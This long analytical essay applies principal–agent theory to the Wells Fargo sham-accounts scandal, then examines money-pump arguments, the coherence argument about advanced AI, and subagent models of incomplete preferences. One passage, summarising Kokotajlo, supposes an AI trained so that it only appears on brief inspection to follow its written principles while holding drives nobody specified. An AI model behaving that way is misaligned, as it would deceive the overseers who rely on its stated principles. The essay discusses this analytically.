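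Owners and managers face what economists call the principal–agent problem, which can arise when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, emphasises that the problem comes from unequal information as well as conflicting aims. In the idealised model, if both parties have the same information, the principal can write a contract that makes it worthwhile for the agent to serve her. If they don't, the agent may do something she doesn't want even when their aims agree. Wells Fargo had a chain of principals and agents, from the shareholders through the board, Stumpf, Tolstedt and the regional managers to the branches, and at any level bad news might not be passed up.

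Jensen and Meckling's theory fits the branch staff better than their leaders. Companies often give managers shares to align them with owners, and these leaders had plenty. The board cancelled about $41 million of Stumpf's unvested shares and $19 million of Tolstedt's, as well as her stock options, then worth about $47 million. Both had a great deal to lose from a scandal, which should have made them want to prevent one but also gave them a reason to hope that the problem was small.

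Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 what happens when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. Suppose a banker divides an eight-hour day between selling accounts and finding out what customers need. The satisfaction she gets from the first hour of either task is worth $40 to her, and each further hour on that task is worth $10 less than the one before. She opens two accounts for each hour of selling. Each hour she spends finding out what customers need raises the share of accounts they will use by 20 percentage points. The bank can count the accounts but can't observe the other work, so it pays a bonus per account.

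| Bonus per account | Hours selling | Hours advising | Accounts opened | Accounts customers use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6.4 |
| $10 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 6.0 |
| $20 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 4.8 |
| $40 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

With a $20 bonus, an hour of selling earns her an extra $40, so a sixth hour of selling is worth $30 to her and a third hour of advice only $20. By the last row, the bonus has doubled the number of accounts, so a manager who looks only at that number will think it works. If the bank could measure advice too and paid the same hourly bonus for it, she would go back to four hours of each. Because it can't, its best option is to pay her a fixed salary. This assumes she will work a full day without a bonus. If she wouldn't, the bank would have to weigh the extra work a bonus produces against the advice she would neglect.

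The example leaves out cheating. A sham account takes a few minutes and needs no customer, so it is the easiest way to raise the count. Measuring quality as well doesn't necessarily help, because employees can fake the second measure too. Some of the bankers who moved customers' money into new accounts said they did it because the bank gave them credit only for funded accounts. The dismissed employees mostly blamed pressure from managers and rarely mentioned bonuses, but the theory applies either way, because the bank is also rewarding sales if employees can lose their jobs for missing sales goals.

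Both theories assume a principal who knows what she wants. Richard Cyert and James March dropped this assumption in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) and described a firm as a coalition of people who want different things and never agree on one ranking of aims. The coalition holds together because each department handles its own problems by its own standards, results only have to be good enough, and the firm attends to its goals one at a time. It may favour steady production in one season and quick delivery in the next, so it seldom has to face the conflict between them.

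Much of this fits Wells Fargo. Its auditors checked whether the bank caught employees who cheated, and rated the controls effective because it did. Its employment lawyers watched the cost of lawsuits by dismissed staff, which was low. Human resources had records of nearly every case but never added them up. Task forces on honest selling met in 2002, 2004 and 2011, and led mainly to more training and monitoring. Every January the branches went back to pushing for new accounts. In early 2015 the risk managers downgraded sales practices from high risk to medium, then raised the rating again in May after the lawsuit.

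Inattention can't be the whole explanation, though. In October 2012, Raphaelson told the chief risk officer that he kept in mind the investor Charlie Munger's saying that low goals lower performance and high goals increase cheating. He was aware of both aims and was choosing between them.

### Was the bank misaligned with itself?

A cynic could say that Wells Fargo wasn't working against its own aims. On this view, it wanted sales and pursued them consistently, and the Vision & Values statement was decoration. When sales and quality conflicted, the bank usually chose sales. Raphaelson reportedly thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one, and the bank kept its sales goals until after regulators had fined it. If what an agent wants is whatever its aggregation rule produces, then the bank wanted these goals and was aligned with itself almost by definition.

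The sham accounts served the bank's commercial aims very badly. Wells Fargo's directors found that low-quality accounts cost the bank money. They also had consultants recalculate the number of products per customer, the figure the bank prized most. Excluding accounts that had never received any money lowered the figure for the last quarter of 2013 only from 6.16 to 6.14. Removing all the suspect accounts and cards as well never lowered it by more than 0.04 in any quarter. The CFPB expected fee refunds to customers to total at least $2.5 million, while the penalties were $185 million. An agent that cared only about profitable growth would have wanted to stop the sham accounts.

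The cynic can answer that the sham accounts were a by-product. On this view, the leaders feared that stricter checks would also reduce sales of accounts that customers used, so they accepted some sham accounts and misjudged how many there were. A coherent agent can make that kind of mistake. To rule this out, we would need to know whether the leaders would have kept the sales goals if they had known the full consequences. Tolstedt's 2004 warning suggests that she understood the mechanism, but many people in the bank believed well into 2015 that the practices did customers no financial harm.

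The toy model that Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar use for a divided agent is too simple for Wells Fargo, because it assumes that all the parts have the same beliefs about the world. The bank's investigators knew of more than 1,200 departures a year, while directors believed there had been about 230 in total. Some of what looks like a conflict of aims was one part of the bank keeping another misinformed.

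Another test is what the bank gave up for its stated values when nobody outside was watching. Before the first newspaper article, it was already losing about a thousand employees a year to dismissals and resignations over sales practices, and it had lowered its sales goals slightly. The dismissals are weaker evidence than they seem, because at least 30% of the division's staff left every year anyway, so replacing another 1% cost little. Federal law also requires banks to insure themselves against dishonest employees, and a bank must dismiss anyone its insurer won't cover. The stated values probably influenced the bank's choices somewhat, but too little to change the sales model.

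One could also deny that the bank had any aims to work against. For Jensen and Meckling, a firm is a legal fiction that links contracts between people, and asking what it wants is as misguided as asking what the wheat market wants. On this view, the bankers wanted to keep their jobs, the managers wanted to hit their numbers, and the sham accounts resulted from these separate aims, as a price results from trading in a market. Pettit would reply that a group is an agent in its own right if it holds itself to its past judgments.

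The cheating persisted for over a decade while much of the branch staff came and went. The funding rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016 as the bank eased its sales goals and tightened its monitoring, mostly with Tolstedt still in charge. This suggests that the rules mattered more than anyone's character. But Jensen and Meckling could still accept all of this, since the rules are part of the contracts.

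We would have better evidence that the bank had aims of its own if people had regularly enforced its commitments even when doing so harmed them, and if the bank had changed course as a result. Stevens raised her concerns with the chief risk officer again in 2015, after Tolstedt had told her not to, and the head of investigations defended his figures before the call in which they were removed. Neither effort changed the bank's course, but lawsuits and fines did. By this standard, Wells Fargo was a poor example of a group agent. We can still say that its parts lacked coherence, because this requires only that the bank officially forbade a practice that its own goals encouraged, and that the practice harmed the bank as well as its customers.

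### Professed principles and actual drives

In *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a survey of the goals that future AI might have, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compares a company with a humanitarian mission, a person who claims to be altruistic, and an advanced AI. For each, he distinguishes the principles it uses when it explicitly weighs its options from the goals that best predict its behaviour. A company's explicit principles are in its mission statement and codes of conduct, a person's are what she tells herself, and an AI's are, for now, arguably visible in its instructions and written reasoning. What each tells outsiders may differ from both its explicit principles and the goals that predict its behaviour.

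Kokotajlo suggests that a two-step rule often describes how such companies act. They first discard the options that clearly conflict with their principles, then choose whichever of the rest brings the most profit, power or prestige. People often do the same with happiness, status or wealth. One Wells Fargo district manager gave a new employee almost exactly this rule, telling him to do whatever it took to meet his numbers unless it was "downright unethical". The two-step rule also explains why the bank could punish forged consent but tolerate useless accounts, which didn't so clearly break a rule. But it describes a single decision-maker, whereas thousands of people made decisions at the bank. The leaders could rule out fraud while their sales goals pushed people in the branches to commit it.

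Kokotajlo leaves open what the equivalent rule would be for AI. He imagines a system whose training rewards it mainly for completing difficult tasks while appearing, on brief inspection, to follow its written principles. The bank rewarded its staff in much the same way, checking whether an account had money in it but not where the money came from.

The analogy is weaker on where the drives come from. LaCroix argues that people who take on a task already have their own values, whereas an AI has only the objective its developers program, so a conflict of aims arises because they can't specify that objective completely. Kokotajlo's comparison suggests that training might also leave a system with drives nobody specified. If so, an AI could resemble the bank more closely than LaCroix allows, but it would have no counterpart to the employees' lives outside work, which made the threat of dismissal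 effective.

Companies and AI may also differ in how well their parts work together. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* notes that companies outperform individuals mainly on tasks that many people can work on in parallel. A contributor to the online discussion *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?* argues that companies contain many competing factions that often fail to coordinate, and that advanced AI will probably do better. A single AI might then avoid failures like the one over the dismissal figures, when people who had the information kept it from those who had asked for it, but an AI system made up of many separate agents might not.

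Finally, a company is easier to investigate than an AI model. The directors' lawyers could read the bank's emails and ask its staff what they had been thinking, and some of the dismissed employees had already written to Stumpf to say that the practice was widespread. Researchers can't question a model's parts one by one, and Kokotajlo expects that they will need good tools for examining its internal workings to find out what its principles are.

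## A chooser who pays to go in a circle: the money pump

A money pump is a series of trades designed to take an agent's money. The agent finds each trade acceptable but ends up with less than it could have kept for free. Wells Fargo's sham accounts also cost the bank money, but no outsider had set out to take it. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that preference cycles are irrational, and some writers on AI use them to predict that advanced systems won't have such cycles.

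In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) gives the example of a pizza customer who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The waiter is about to hand her a slice of mushroom pizza.

1. She pays a penny to have pineapple instead.
2. The waiter offers to replace the pineapple with onion at no charge, and she accepts.
3. He offers to replace the onion with mushroom, again at no charge, and she accepts.

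She now has the slice she started with and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy would have done strictly better, here by leaving her with both the slice and the penny. If the waiter repeats the offers, she will accept them again, and a hundred rounds will cost her a dollar. Any of the six ways to rank three toppings without ties would protect her from this series of offers, so the example doesn't show which of her preferences she should change.

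The money pump goes back to *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), which credits the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In the example, Mr. S. can become a full professor at $5,000 a year, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by $500, but the higher salary when they differ by $1,000. Tversky later found the same kind of threshold rule in his students. Mr. S. pays the department head $25 to move from assistant to associate professor, and another $25 to move from associate to full professor. Because he prefers being an assistant professor to being a full one, the head then offers to move him back for a further payment.

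The bribes were their second argument. Their first was that a rational choice is one to which the chooser prefers no other option, and that Mr. S. can't make one because he would always prefer a different job to the one he picks. He might reply that he doesn't meet their definition, but it is harder to dismiss paying $75 to end up where he began.

The argument requires Mr. S. to hold all three preferences throughout. Davidson and colleagues say they would reconsider their verdict if he had changed his mind between choices. A person whose ranking varies from week to week may also pay to get back something she used to have, but nobody can count on her to do it. If Regenwetter and colleagues are right that stable cycles over ordinary gambles are rare, few people would be easy to pump with them.

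### A chooser who looks ahead

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a chooser who sees where the trades lead can refuse them. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that losing money to someone who knows more than you do is not necessarily a sign of irrationality, so the argument only works if the chooser knows all the offers in advance.

The customer can do better than declining the first swap if she uses backward induction. She predicts her last choice first, then uses that prediction to work out the choice before it, and so on back to the start. (Strotz's consistent planning works the same way.) She knows that if she ever holds the onion slice, she will swap it for mushroom. Accepting the onion therefore means ending up with mushroom, and she prefers pineapple to mushroom. So she happily pays a penny for the pineapple and then stops trading, and the pump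 fails.

*Money pump with foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) presents a pump that works even on a chooser who looks ahead. In a simplified version, the exploiter repeats any offer she refuses, up to three offers in all. But the argument requires her to predict what she would do after an irrational choice, and someone who has just made one mistake has less reason to trust herself not to make another.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem by asking for the money at the start. In the pizza version, the customer again has a mushroom slice, and accepting any offer ends the series:

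```
Offer 1: pay a penny to keep the mushroom slice
 ├─ accept  → mushroom, one penny poorer
 └─ decline
     Offer 2: swap the mushroom for onion
      ├─ accept  → onion
      └─ decline
          Offer 3: swap the mushroom for pineapple
           ├─ accept  → pineapple
           └─ decline → mushroom, nothing paid
```

She reasons backwards:

- At offer 3, she would take the pineapple, because she prefers it to mushroom.
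- At offer 2, declining would therefore lead to pineapple. She prefers onion to pineapple, so she would take the onion.
- At offer 1, declining would therefore lead to onion. She prefers mushroom to onion, even at the cost of a penny, so she pays.

If she had declined all three offers, she would have kept the slice for free.

This argument doesn't require her to expect to choose rationally after a mistake. Suppose it were rational to decline both of the first two offers. She would then reach offer 3 without having done anything irrational, so she would expect to choose rationally there and take the pineapple. But then declining the onion would have been irrational. So if declining offer 1 were rational, she would take the onion at offer 2. She prefers mushroom minus a penny to onion, so declining offer 1 is irrational.

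The loss can be much larger than a penny. If she will pay one cent more whenever she prefers one slice to another, however much she has already spent, a longer series of offers will make her pay $1,000,000.02 at the first offer for the slice she already has.

Her payment resembles the precommitment Strotz described. She pays the waiter to stop making offers because she knows what she would do if he continued. But her preferences never change, whereas Ulysses has himself tied up because he expects his to change. Gustafsson accepts that paying at offer 1 is reasonable for someone with her preferences, but he thinks the preferences themselves are irrational.

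### Keeping to a plan

She could instead decide in advance to decline every offer, and then do so. Philosophers call this resolute choice, which means following a plan even where one would choose differently without it. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser.

The plan is easy to follow at the first two offers, because she would rather have the slice for free than pay for it, and she prefers mushroom to onion. It becomes hard to follow at offer 3, when she has a mushroom slice and the waiter offers her pineapple for free. No more offers will follow, so accepting can't cost her anything later. She strictly prefers pineapple, but her plan requires her to turn it down.

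Gustafsson examines several accounts of how she might do this. He considers it irrational for her to act against her preference, because her preferences should already include everything she cares about. If adopting the plan changes her preferences so that she likes mushroom best, she escapes the pump only by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what the argument was meant to show she should do. If the plan makes her unable to accept the pineapple, it works like the ropes that held Ulysses. But then she has a way of binding herself that wasn't among her original options, and we could redescribe the problem so that using it isn't worthwhile.

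She might also care about keeping her plans, or about not being pumped. "Mushroom, having kept my plan" would then be a different outcome from plain mushroom, and she might prefer it to pineapple. Defenders of Allais' choosers do the same when they add regret to the outcomes. Gustafsson replies that whatever reasons she had for the plan no longer apply at offer 3, so caring about it for its own sake is irrational. He makes a similar point about caring whether one has been pumped, comparing it to caring about a sunk cost.

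These replies assume that only the options still open to her matter. Ainslie's account of willpower fits that assumption, while Korsgaard would reject it. Rabinowicz's view is closer to Gustafsson's. He suggests that rationality in action is local, not global, and concludes that it doesn't require anyone to be resolute.

The dispute matters less for predicting what a machine will do. Engineers could presumably build a system that sticks to its plans, and it would avoid losing its penny whether or not philosophers considered it rational. But its choices would not reliably show its preferences. Someone who saw only its response to offer 3 would conclude that it prefers mushroom to pineapple, even though it would choose pineapple if it had never made the plan.

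### The self-torturer

A cycle over pizza toppings is easy to give up. The philosopher Warren Quinn described one that is much harder to dismiss. In Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, a man agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body, on these terms:

- The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. The increase from one setting to the next is too small for him to feel.
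- At the start of each week he may try out different settings, after which the dial returns to where it was.
- He then either stays at that setting or moves up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, and he can never go back.

He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, because he feels no difference and is $10,000 richer. He prefers 2 to 1 for the same reason, and so on up to 1,000. After a little over nineteen years of weekly moves, he has $10 million but is in excruciating pain, and he would much rather be at 0 with nothing. His preferences form a cycle, although each seems sensible and nobody has deceived him.

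Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show how to extend the pump with the early payment to cycles of any length, so it works on him too. An exploiter first asks for a fee to leave him at 0. If he refuses, the exploiter offers to move him straight to 1,000 with its $10 million, then to 999 with its $9.99 million, and so on down to 1. The offers end once he accepts one. At the last offer, he would take setting 1 over setting 0. At the offer before, he would therefore take 2, because refusing it would lead to 1. By the same reasoning, he would take 1,000 at the first offer after the fee. He dreads that outcome, so he pays the fee, even though he could have stayed at 0 for free by refusing every offer.

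Quinn's solution is for the man to choose a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it. If he picks setting 15, he must refuse to move to 16, although he would feel no difference and would earn $10,000. The customer faced the same problem at offer 3. It is especially awkward for Quinn because he treats rationality as serving the agent's preferences, so he has to explain why the man should turn down something he prefers.

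Another reply is that the man shouldn't have all these preferences. Davidson and colleagues had already considered a series of options in which the first and last differ in value, but nobody can detect a difference between neighbours. They argued that a rational person must accept that some neighbours differ in value, even if he can't tell which. On this view, the man's mistake is to conclude that a change he can't feel makes him no worse off.

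He may even be able to detect the difference indirectly. Gustafsson makes this point about cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar, where only the first and last taste different from each other. A drinker can tell the first two cups apart because only the one-lump cup tastes different from the three-lump cup. Suppose the self-torturer can feel a difference of 30 settings but not of 29. Setting 30 then feels different from 0 but the same as 1, so he can tell 0 and 1 apart by comparing each with 30, which his weekly trials allow him to do.

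If the pain at 1,000 outweighs $10 million, and the harm of the whole climb is the sum of the harms of its steps, then at least one step does more harm than its $10,000 is worth. The man could deny that the harms add up this way by arguing that pain matters only as he feels it and that no single step feels worse. But he would then have to say that a thousand changes, each of which improves his situation, together ruin it. Quinn assumed that "better than" is transitive and said only that the man's preferences are not. That view seems more plausible. If it is right, the man prefers to take at least one step that makes his life worse, so his preferences, though understandable, are not a good guide to what is best for him.

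### The coherence argument about AI

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Yudkowsky both used considerations of this kind to argue about advanced AI. Stated as premises and a conclusion, the coherence argument is:

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.
2. Advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
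3. Therefore, advanced AI will behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* defines a coherence theorem as a result showing that an agent suffers some penalty unless its beliefs or behaviour can be viewed as consistent in some way. Yudkowsky describes a large family of these theorems that all point to the same core properties.

The best-known theorem in this area, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, is a representation theorem. It shows which preferences a utility function can represent, but it doesn't cover trades, prices or losses, so it doesn't establish premise 1. An agent that breaks one of the four axioms has no such utility function, but the theorem doesn't rule out that it may do perfectly well without one. To show that the agent will lose something, we need a money pump for each axiom, and a pump depends on assumptions about how the agent chooses,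 which may be reasonable but aren't theorems. For example, the assumption may be that the agent reasons backwards, or that it won't stick to a plan against its preferences.

Gustafsson tries to supply the missing pumps. His pump for independence works on Allais' chooser, who preferred $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 to $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34, with nothing on the rest. Suppose she holds the $2,500 option, but would rather have a certain $2,400 if she learned that the winning ticket was one of the first 34. A dealer offers to make no further offers if she pays him a dollar. If she declines and the winning ticket is one of the first 34, he will offer to swap her gamble for $2,400. She knows that she would accept, so declining amounts to taking the $2,400 option. She likes that less than the $2,500 option minus a dollar, so she pays, even though she could have kept the $2,500 option for free by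 refusing both offers. If she would instead keep the gamble after learning about the ticket, the dealer can exploit her other choice, between the certain $2,400 and the slightly riskier option, in the same way.

Continuity is a weaker case. Someone might refuse to accept any risk of sudden death, however small, for the chance of a second candy bar. The most Gustafsson can show is that such a person would pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk. She gets something for her money, so he calls this almost a money-pump argument. In Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales concludes that premise 1 is unsupported for this reason alone. (Critics have also attacked the pump for completeness, on which several of the others depend.)

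Even a perfect set of pumps would show only that the agent could lose something in some possible situation. This is enough for Gustafsson, who thinks that whether someone is rational can't depend on the situations she happens to meet. He says his argument doesn't aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. But Premise 2 is a prediction. If an AI system has preferences that would cost it money in a situation that never arises, its developers have no loss to notice and correct.

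### Whether advanced AI would meet an exploiter

The case for premise 2 is that developers will work hard to make AI competent. They will keep the systems that perform well and drop the others, and AI will help improve the next generation. A system that is easy to exploit is less competent, so this work should make AI harder to exploit.

Bales accepts that there may be some pressure toward coherent preferences but doubts that it will make them perfectly coherent. To run a money pump, someone has to know the system's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to trade. If a system has a preference cycle over rare minerals, only someone with access to those minerals can exploit it. A person who wants to take money from an AI also has easier methods, such as feeding it false information or trading on better knowledge of the stock market, and these would work just as well on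 an AI with perfectly coherent preferences.

Many company boards, for example, operate in a competitive environment and decide by majority vote, which can produce the same cycles as Condorcet's three voters. Bales infers that either the danger of exploitation is small in practice or majority voting has compensating benefits. He also notes that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the axioms, so greater intelligence may not bring greater coherence.

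Coherence also has drawbacks. Effort that goes into removing cycles can't go into other things, such as teaching the system about finance. If the system represents the world in fine detail, always choosing as if it maximised expected utility may require more computation than any machine could perform. And a system that designs its own successor may keep a cycle, because removing it would mean discarding one of its current preferences.

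But an incoherent agent can lose out without meeting an exploiter. Yudkowsky gives the example of Alice, who has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. She could have traded with three strangers who knew nothing about each other or her preferences. She lost 3 apples because she valued an orange at four apples when buying and at two or three when selling. Similarly, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible might pay $1 million for a transplant that saves one child but refuse $100,000 for a dialysis machine that saves three people. By buying the machine instead, he could save two more people and have $900,000 left over.

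This kind of waste is probably a stronger reason to expect coherence than the danger of money pumps. It applies to any system that makes many trade-offs between the same goods, and the system's developers can often see the loss in its results. But it gives little reason to expect coherence in choices the system rarely makes, or in choices where nobody has decided what counts as a loss.

A weaker conclusion is therefore easier to defend. Bales suggests that competition and training may push AI towards approximating an expected utility maximiser, especially in situations that it is likely to encounter and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. Yudkowsky also accepts that computation sets a limit, but suggests that a powerful AI may still look coherent to us, because we won't detect any circle that the AI itself can't detect.

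Even if we knew that an AI behaves as if it maximised expected utility, we might still be able to predict very little about what it will do. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to exchange the carrot for an apple. The agent looks as if it has been pumped, but it may have wanted a banana at the first exchange, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, and been glad to pay each time. When outcomes are described this finely, any behaviour fits some utility function. To make a prediction, we would have to know in advance which differences between outcomes the system cares about, and we can't learn that from the coherence argument.

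## A chooser made of several parts: incomplete preferences

The pizza customer lost her penny because she had a preference about every pair of toppings and those preferences formed a circle. An agent can also break the four axioms by leaving some pair of options unranked. Its preferences are then incomplete, and no utility function can represent them. The coherence argument covers such an agent only if someone can show that it would lose something too.

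Leaving two options unranked is different from being indifferent between them. If you are indifferent between two ten-dollar bills, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who can't decide between those two probably still can't decide when the egg comes with a dollar.

### A committee in which every member has a veto

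*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a chooser that likes plain cheese pizza least and pizza with both pepperoni and mushroom best. If it has a pizza with just one of these toppings, it won't trade it for a pizza with just the other. It behaves like a committee of two that changes its pizza only if neither member objects. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. Wentworth calls the members subagents, meaning parts of an agent that we model as having their own consistent preferences.

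A money pump would leave this committee with the same slice and a penny less, which is worse for both members. Nobody can do this to the committee, because it accepts a trade only if each member ends up at least as well off as before, so no series of trades can leave either member worse off than at the start. Majority voting doesn't prevent money pumps, as the example of Condorcet's voters showed. The veto committee also satisfies most of Arrow's conditions, and his theorem doesn't rule it out because it doesn't always produce a complete ranking.

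A utility function can't describe the committee by giving pepperoni and mushroom the same score, though this nearly works with only four pizzas. If the waiter also has a larger slice of pepperoni, the committee will swap the small pepperoni slice for it, since one member gains and the other doesn't mind. But the committee still won't swap mushroom for the large pepperoni slice, or the reverse. If unranked options had equal scores, small pepperoni, mushroom and large pepperoni would all have the same score, even though the committee prefers large pepperoni to small.

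This kind of committee can represent any transitive preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. The chooser prefers B to A when every member gives B at least as much utility as A and at least one member gives it more. Two members are enough for the pizzas, though other preferences may need more. Wentworth left open whether the result extends to choices under uncertainty. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, gives a closely related theorem. If an agent's preferences over uncertain prospects satisfy a standard set of axioms other than completeness, a set of expected utilities represents them, much as if each belonged to a committee member.

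Wentworth was originally thinking of financial markets, which are hard to exploit but don't seem to maximise anything. The trades a market accepts depend on which of its traders are rich, which in turn depends on its history. The traders won't spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market keeps its current distribution, just as the chooser keeps its slice. Wentworth suspected that people are similar, and that a complete scan of a brain would show several optimisers negotiating.

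The model may describe some people's inertia, but it doesn't describe a craving that wins every time. If the woman who made a rule against drinking were a committee of this kind, she would leave the wine on the bar if she arrived without a glass, but keep it if someone handed her one. In a comment on Wentworth's post, one reader suggested that in people with weak wills, groups of parts fight for control. Another replied that if we count only the parts strong enough to block a decision, the result still looks like a committee that needs unanimity. The model can then still apply, but we would have to find out each time which parts are strong enough.

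### Why the parts would sign a contract

Four years later, Wentworth withdrew his claim that such a chooser need not be flawed. Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, had convinced him that a committee with vetoes misses gains that all its members want. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) sets out the argument.

Suppose a man has one part that cares about his work and another that cares about his family. Next weekend he will receive one of two invitations, each equally likely, and if he declines it he will stay at home:

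| | Work part | Family part |
|---|---|---|
| He accepts a paid job | +3 | −1 |
| He accepts a family gathering | −1 | +3 |
| Average if he accepts whichever comes | +1 | +1 |
| Average if his parts use their vetoes | 0 | 0 |

If the parts wait until the invitation arrives to decide, one of them will veto it. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever invitation comes, each can expect to gain 1. Vetoing everything is therefore a dominated strategy by the standards of both parts, although nobody has taken anything from the man.

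The agreement has to hold once the invitation arrives, but if the invitation is for the job, the family part would do better to veto it. Companies can enforce contracts in court, and a machine might be able to rewrite its own decision procedure, but a person has weaker means. Ainslie's truce between successive selves might help, because a veto this weekend would give the work part a reason to veto the next family gathering. But if there is only one weekend, the man needs something like the resolve the pizza customer needed to refuse her pineapple.

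Wentworth and Lorell's own example doesn't depend on two contrasting situations. They imagine choosing a pizza together, with these utilities:

| | David Lorell | John Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If they gave up their vetoes, they could sometimes switch from mushroom to anchovy and sometimes from anchovy to pepperoni, and these switches would partly cancel out.

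The terms depend on how often each offer comes up. Suppose that in a hundred evenings, they will be offered anchovy in place of mushroom 20 times and pepperoni in place of anchovy 40 times. If both give up their vetoes, David gains 2 points on each of 20 evenings and loses 1 on each of 40, so he has no reason to sign. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise. John gives up his veto, and David gives up his only if a coin lands heads when they sign. On average, they eat anchovy as often as before but have pepperoni instead of mushroom on 20 evenings, and each can expect to gain 20 points.

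The contract also gives them preferences that a utility function can represent. If the coin lands heads, they rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If it lands tails, pepperoni and anchovy remain unranked relative to each other, but the two toppings can now have the same score because both rank below sausage and above mushroom.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that this holds generally. Whenever an agent prefers B to A but can't rank C against either, a randomised contract can make B more likely and A less likely without changing the chance of C. Once no such trio remains, a utility function can represent the agent's preferences by giving unranked options the same score. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because the agent has an incentive to complete them.

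They describe the argument as informal and point out several gaps. It assumes that the parts look ahead when they sign contracts but not when they trade, and that they have the same beliefs about which offers will come. Negotiations could also break down, as they do between people. Economists mostly deny that real markets behave like a single agent, which suggests that traders leave many such contracts unsigned. Wentworth and Lorell reply that anyone who arranged the missing contracts could take a share of the gains. But if that money has been available all along, the contracts may be harder to write than the model implies.

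Philosophers disagree about a related case, a choice between gambles over prizes an agent can't rank. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, then adds a dollar to the left box. Both boxes offer the same chances, but the left box's prizes are slightly better. Yet whichever way the coin fell, the agent doesn't prefer what is in the left box to what is in the right. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) argues that the agent must prefer the left box, against the view that it may choose either. The choice resembles the man's weekend. A committee that decides before it knows how the coin fell will agree on the left box, because every member expects to gain, but it might be unable to agree if it already knew which prize was where.

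### From contracts to one utility function

A contract that leaves no mutual gain unclaimed makes the man's choices look like those of a single agent with a weighted utility function. Let w be the weight of the work part and 1 − w the weight of the family part. He accepts an invitation if

w × (gain to the work part) + (1 − w) × (gain to the family part) > 0

With equal weights, the job and the gathering each score 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = 1, so he accepts either. He also accepts either for any other w between 1/4 and 3/4. If w is above 3/4, he accepts only the job, and the work part gains 1.5 on average while the family part loses 0.5.

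The economist John Harsanyi proved a general theorem about this. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) states the theorem for a machine that acts for several people, but it applies equally to an agent that acts for several parts.

**Harsanyi's aggregation theorem** says that if all parties have the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises the expected value of

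w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

where U₁, U₂ and so on are the parties' utility functions and the weights never change.

With two parties, we can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with one party's expected utility on each axis. Since the machine can toss a coin between any two policies, the points form a region without dents. A policy is Pareto optimal if it lies on the upper right edge of this region. At any point on that edge, we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it, and the slope of the line gives the weights.

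The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A man who accepts only the job also has a Pareto-optimal policy, because nothing else he could do would give his work part as much. His family part would refuse such a contract, since it can get 0 by vetoing everything. The vetoes therefore narrow down the possible weights, and bargaining has to settle which of the remaining ones to use. The weights also don't measure how much each part matters, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If we doubled all the family part's utilities, we would have to halve its weight relative to the work part's to get the same choices.

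This partly answers the difficulty about comparing criteria, such as the wine's appeal and the woman's rule. Even if there is no prior fact about how much one criterion counts against the other, the parts create an exchange rate between the criteria when they agree to a contract. The man's resulting preferences satisfy all four axioms, but his parts still want different things, and the family part still loses when the job comes up.

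### When the parts disagree about the facts

Fixed weights stop working if the parties have different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20, and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

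If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. But Alice and Bob would both prefer a bet in which she gets the whole cake if it is red and he gets it if it is green. By their own beliefs, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet.

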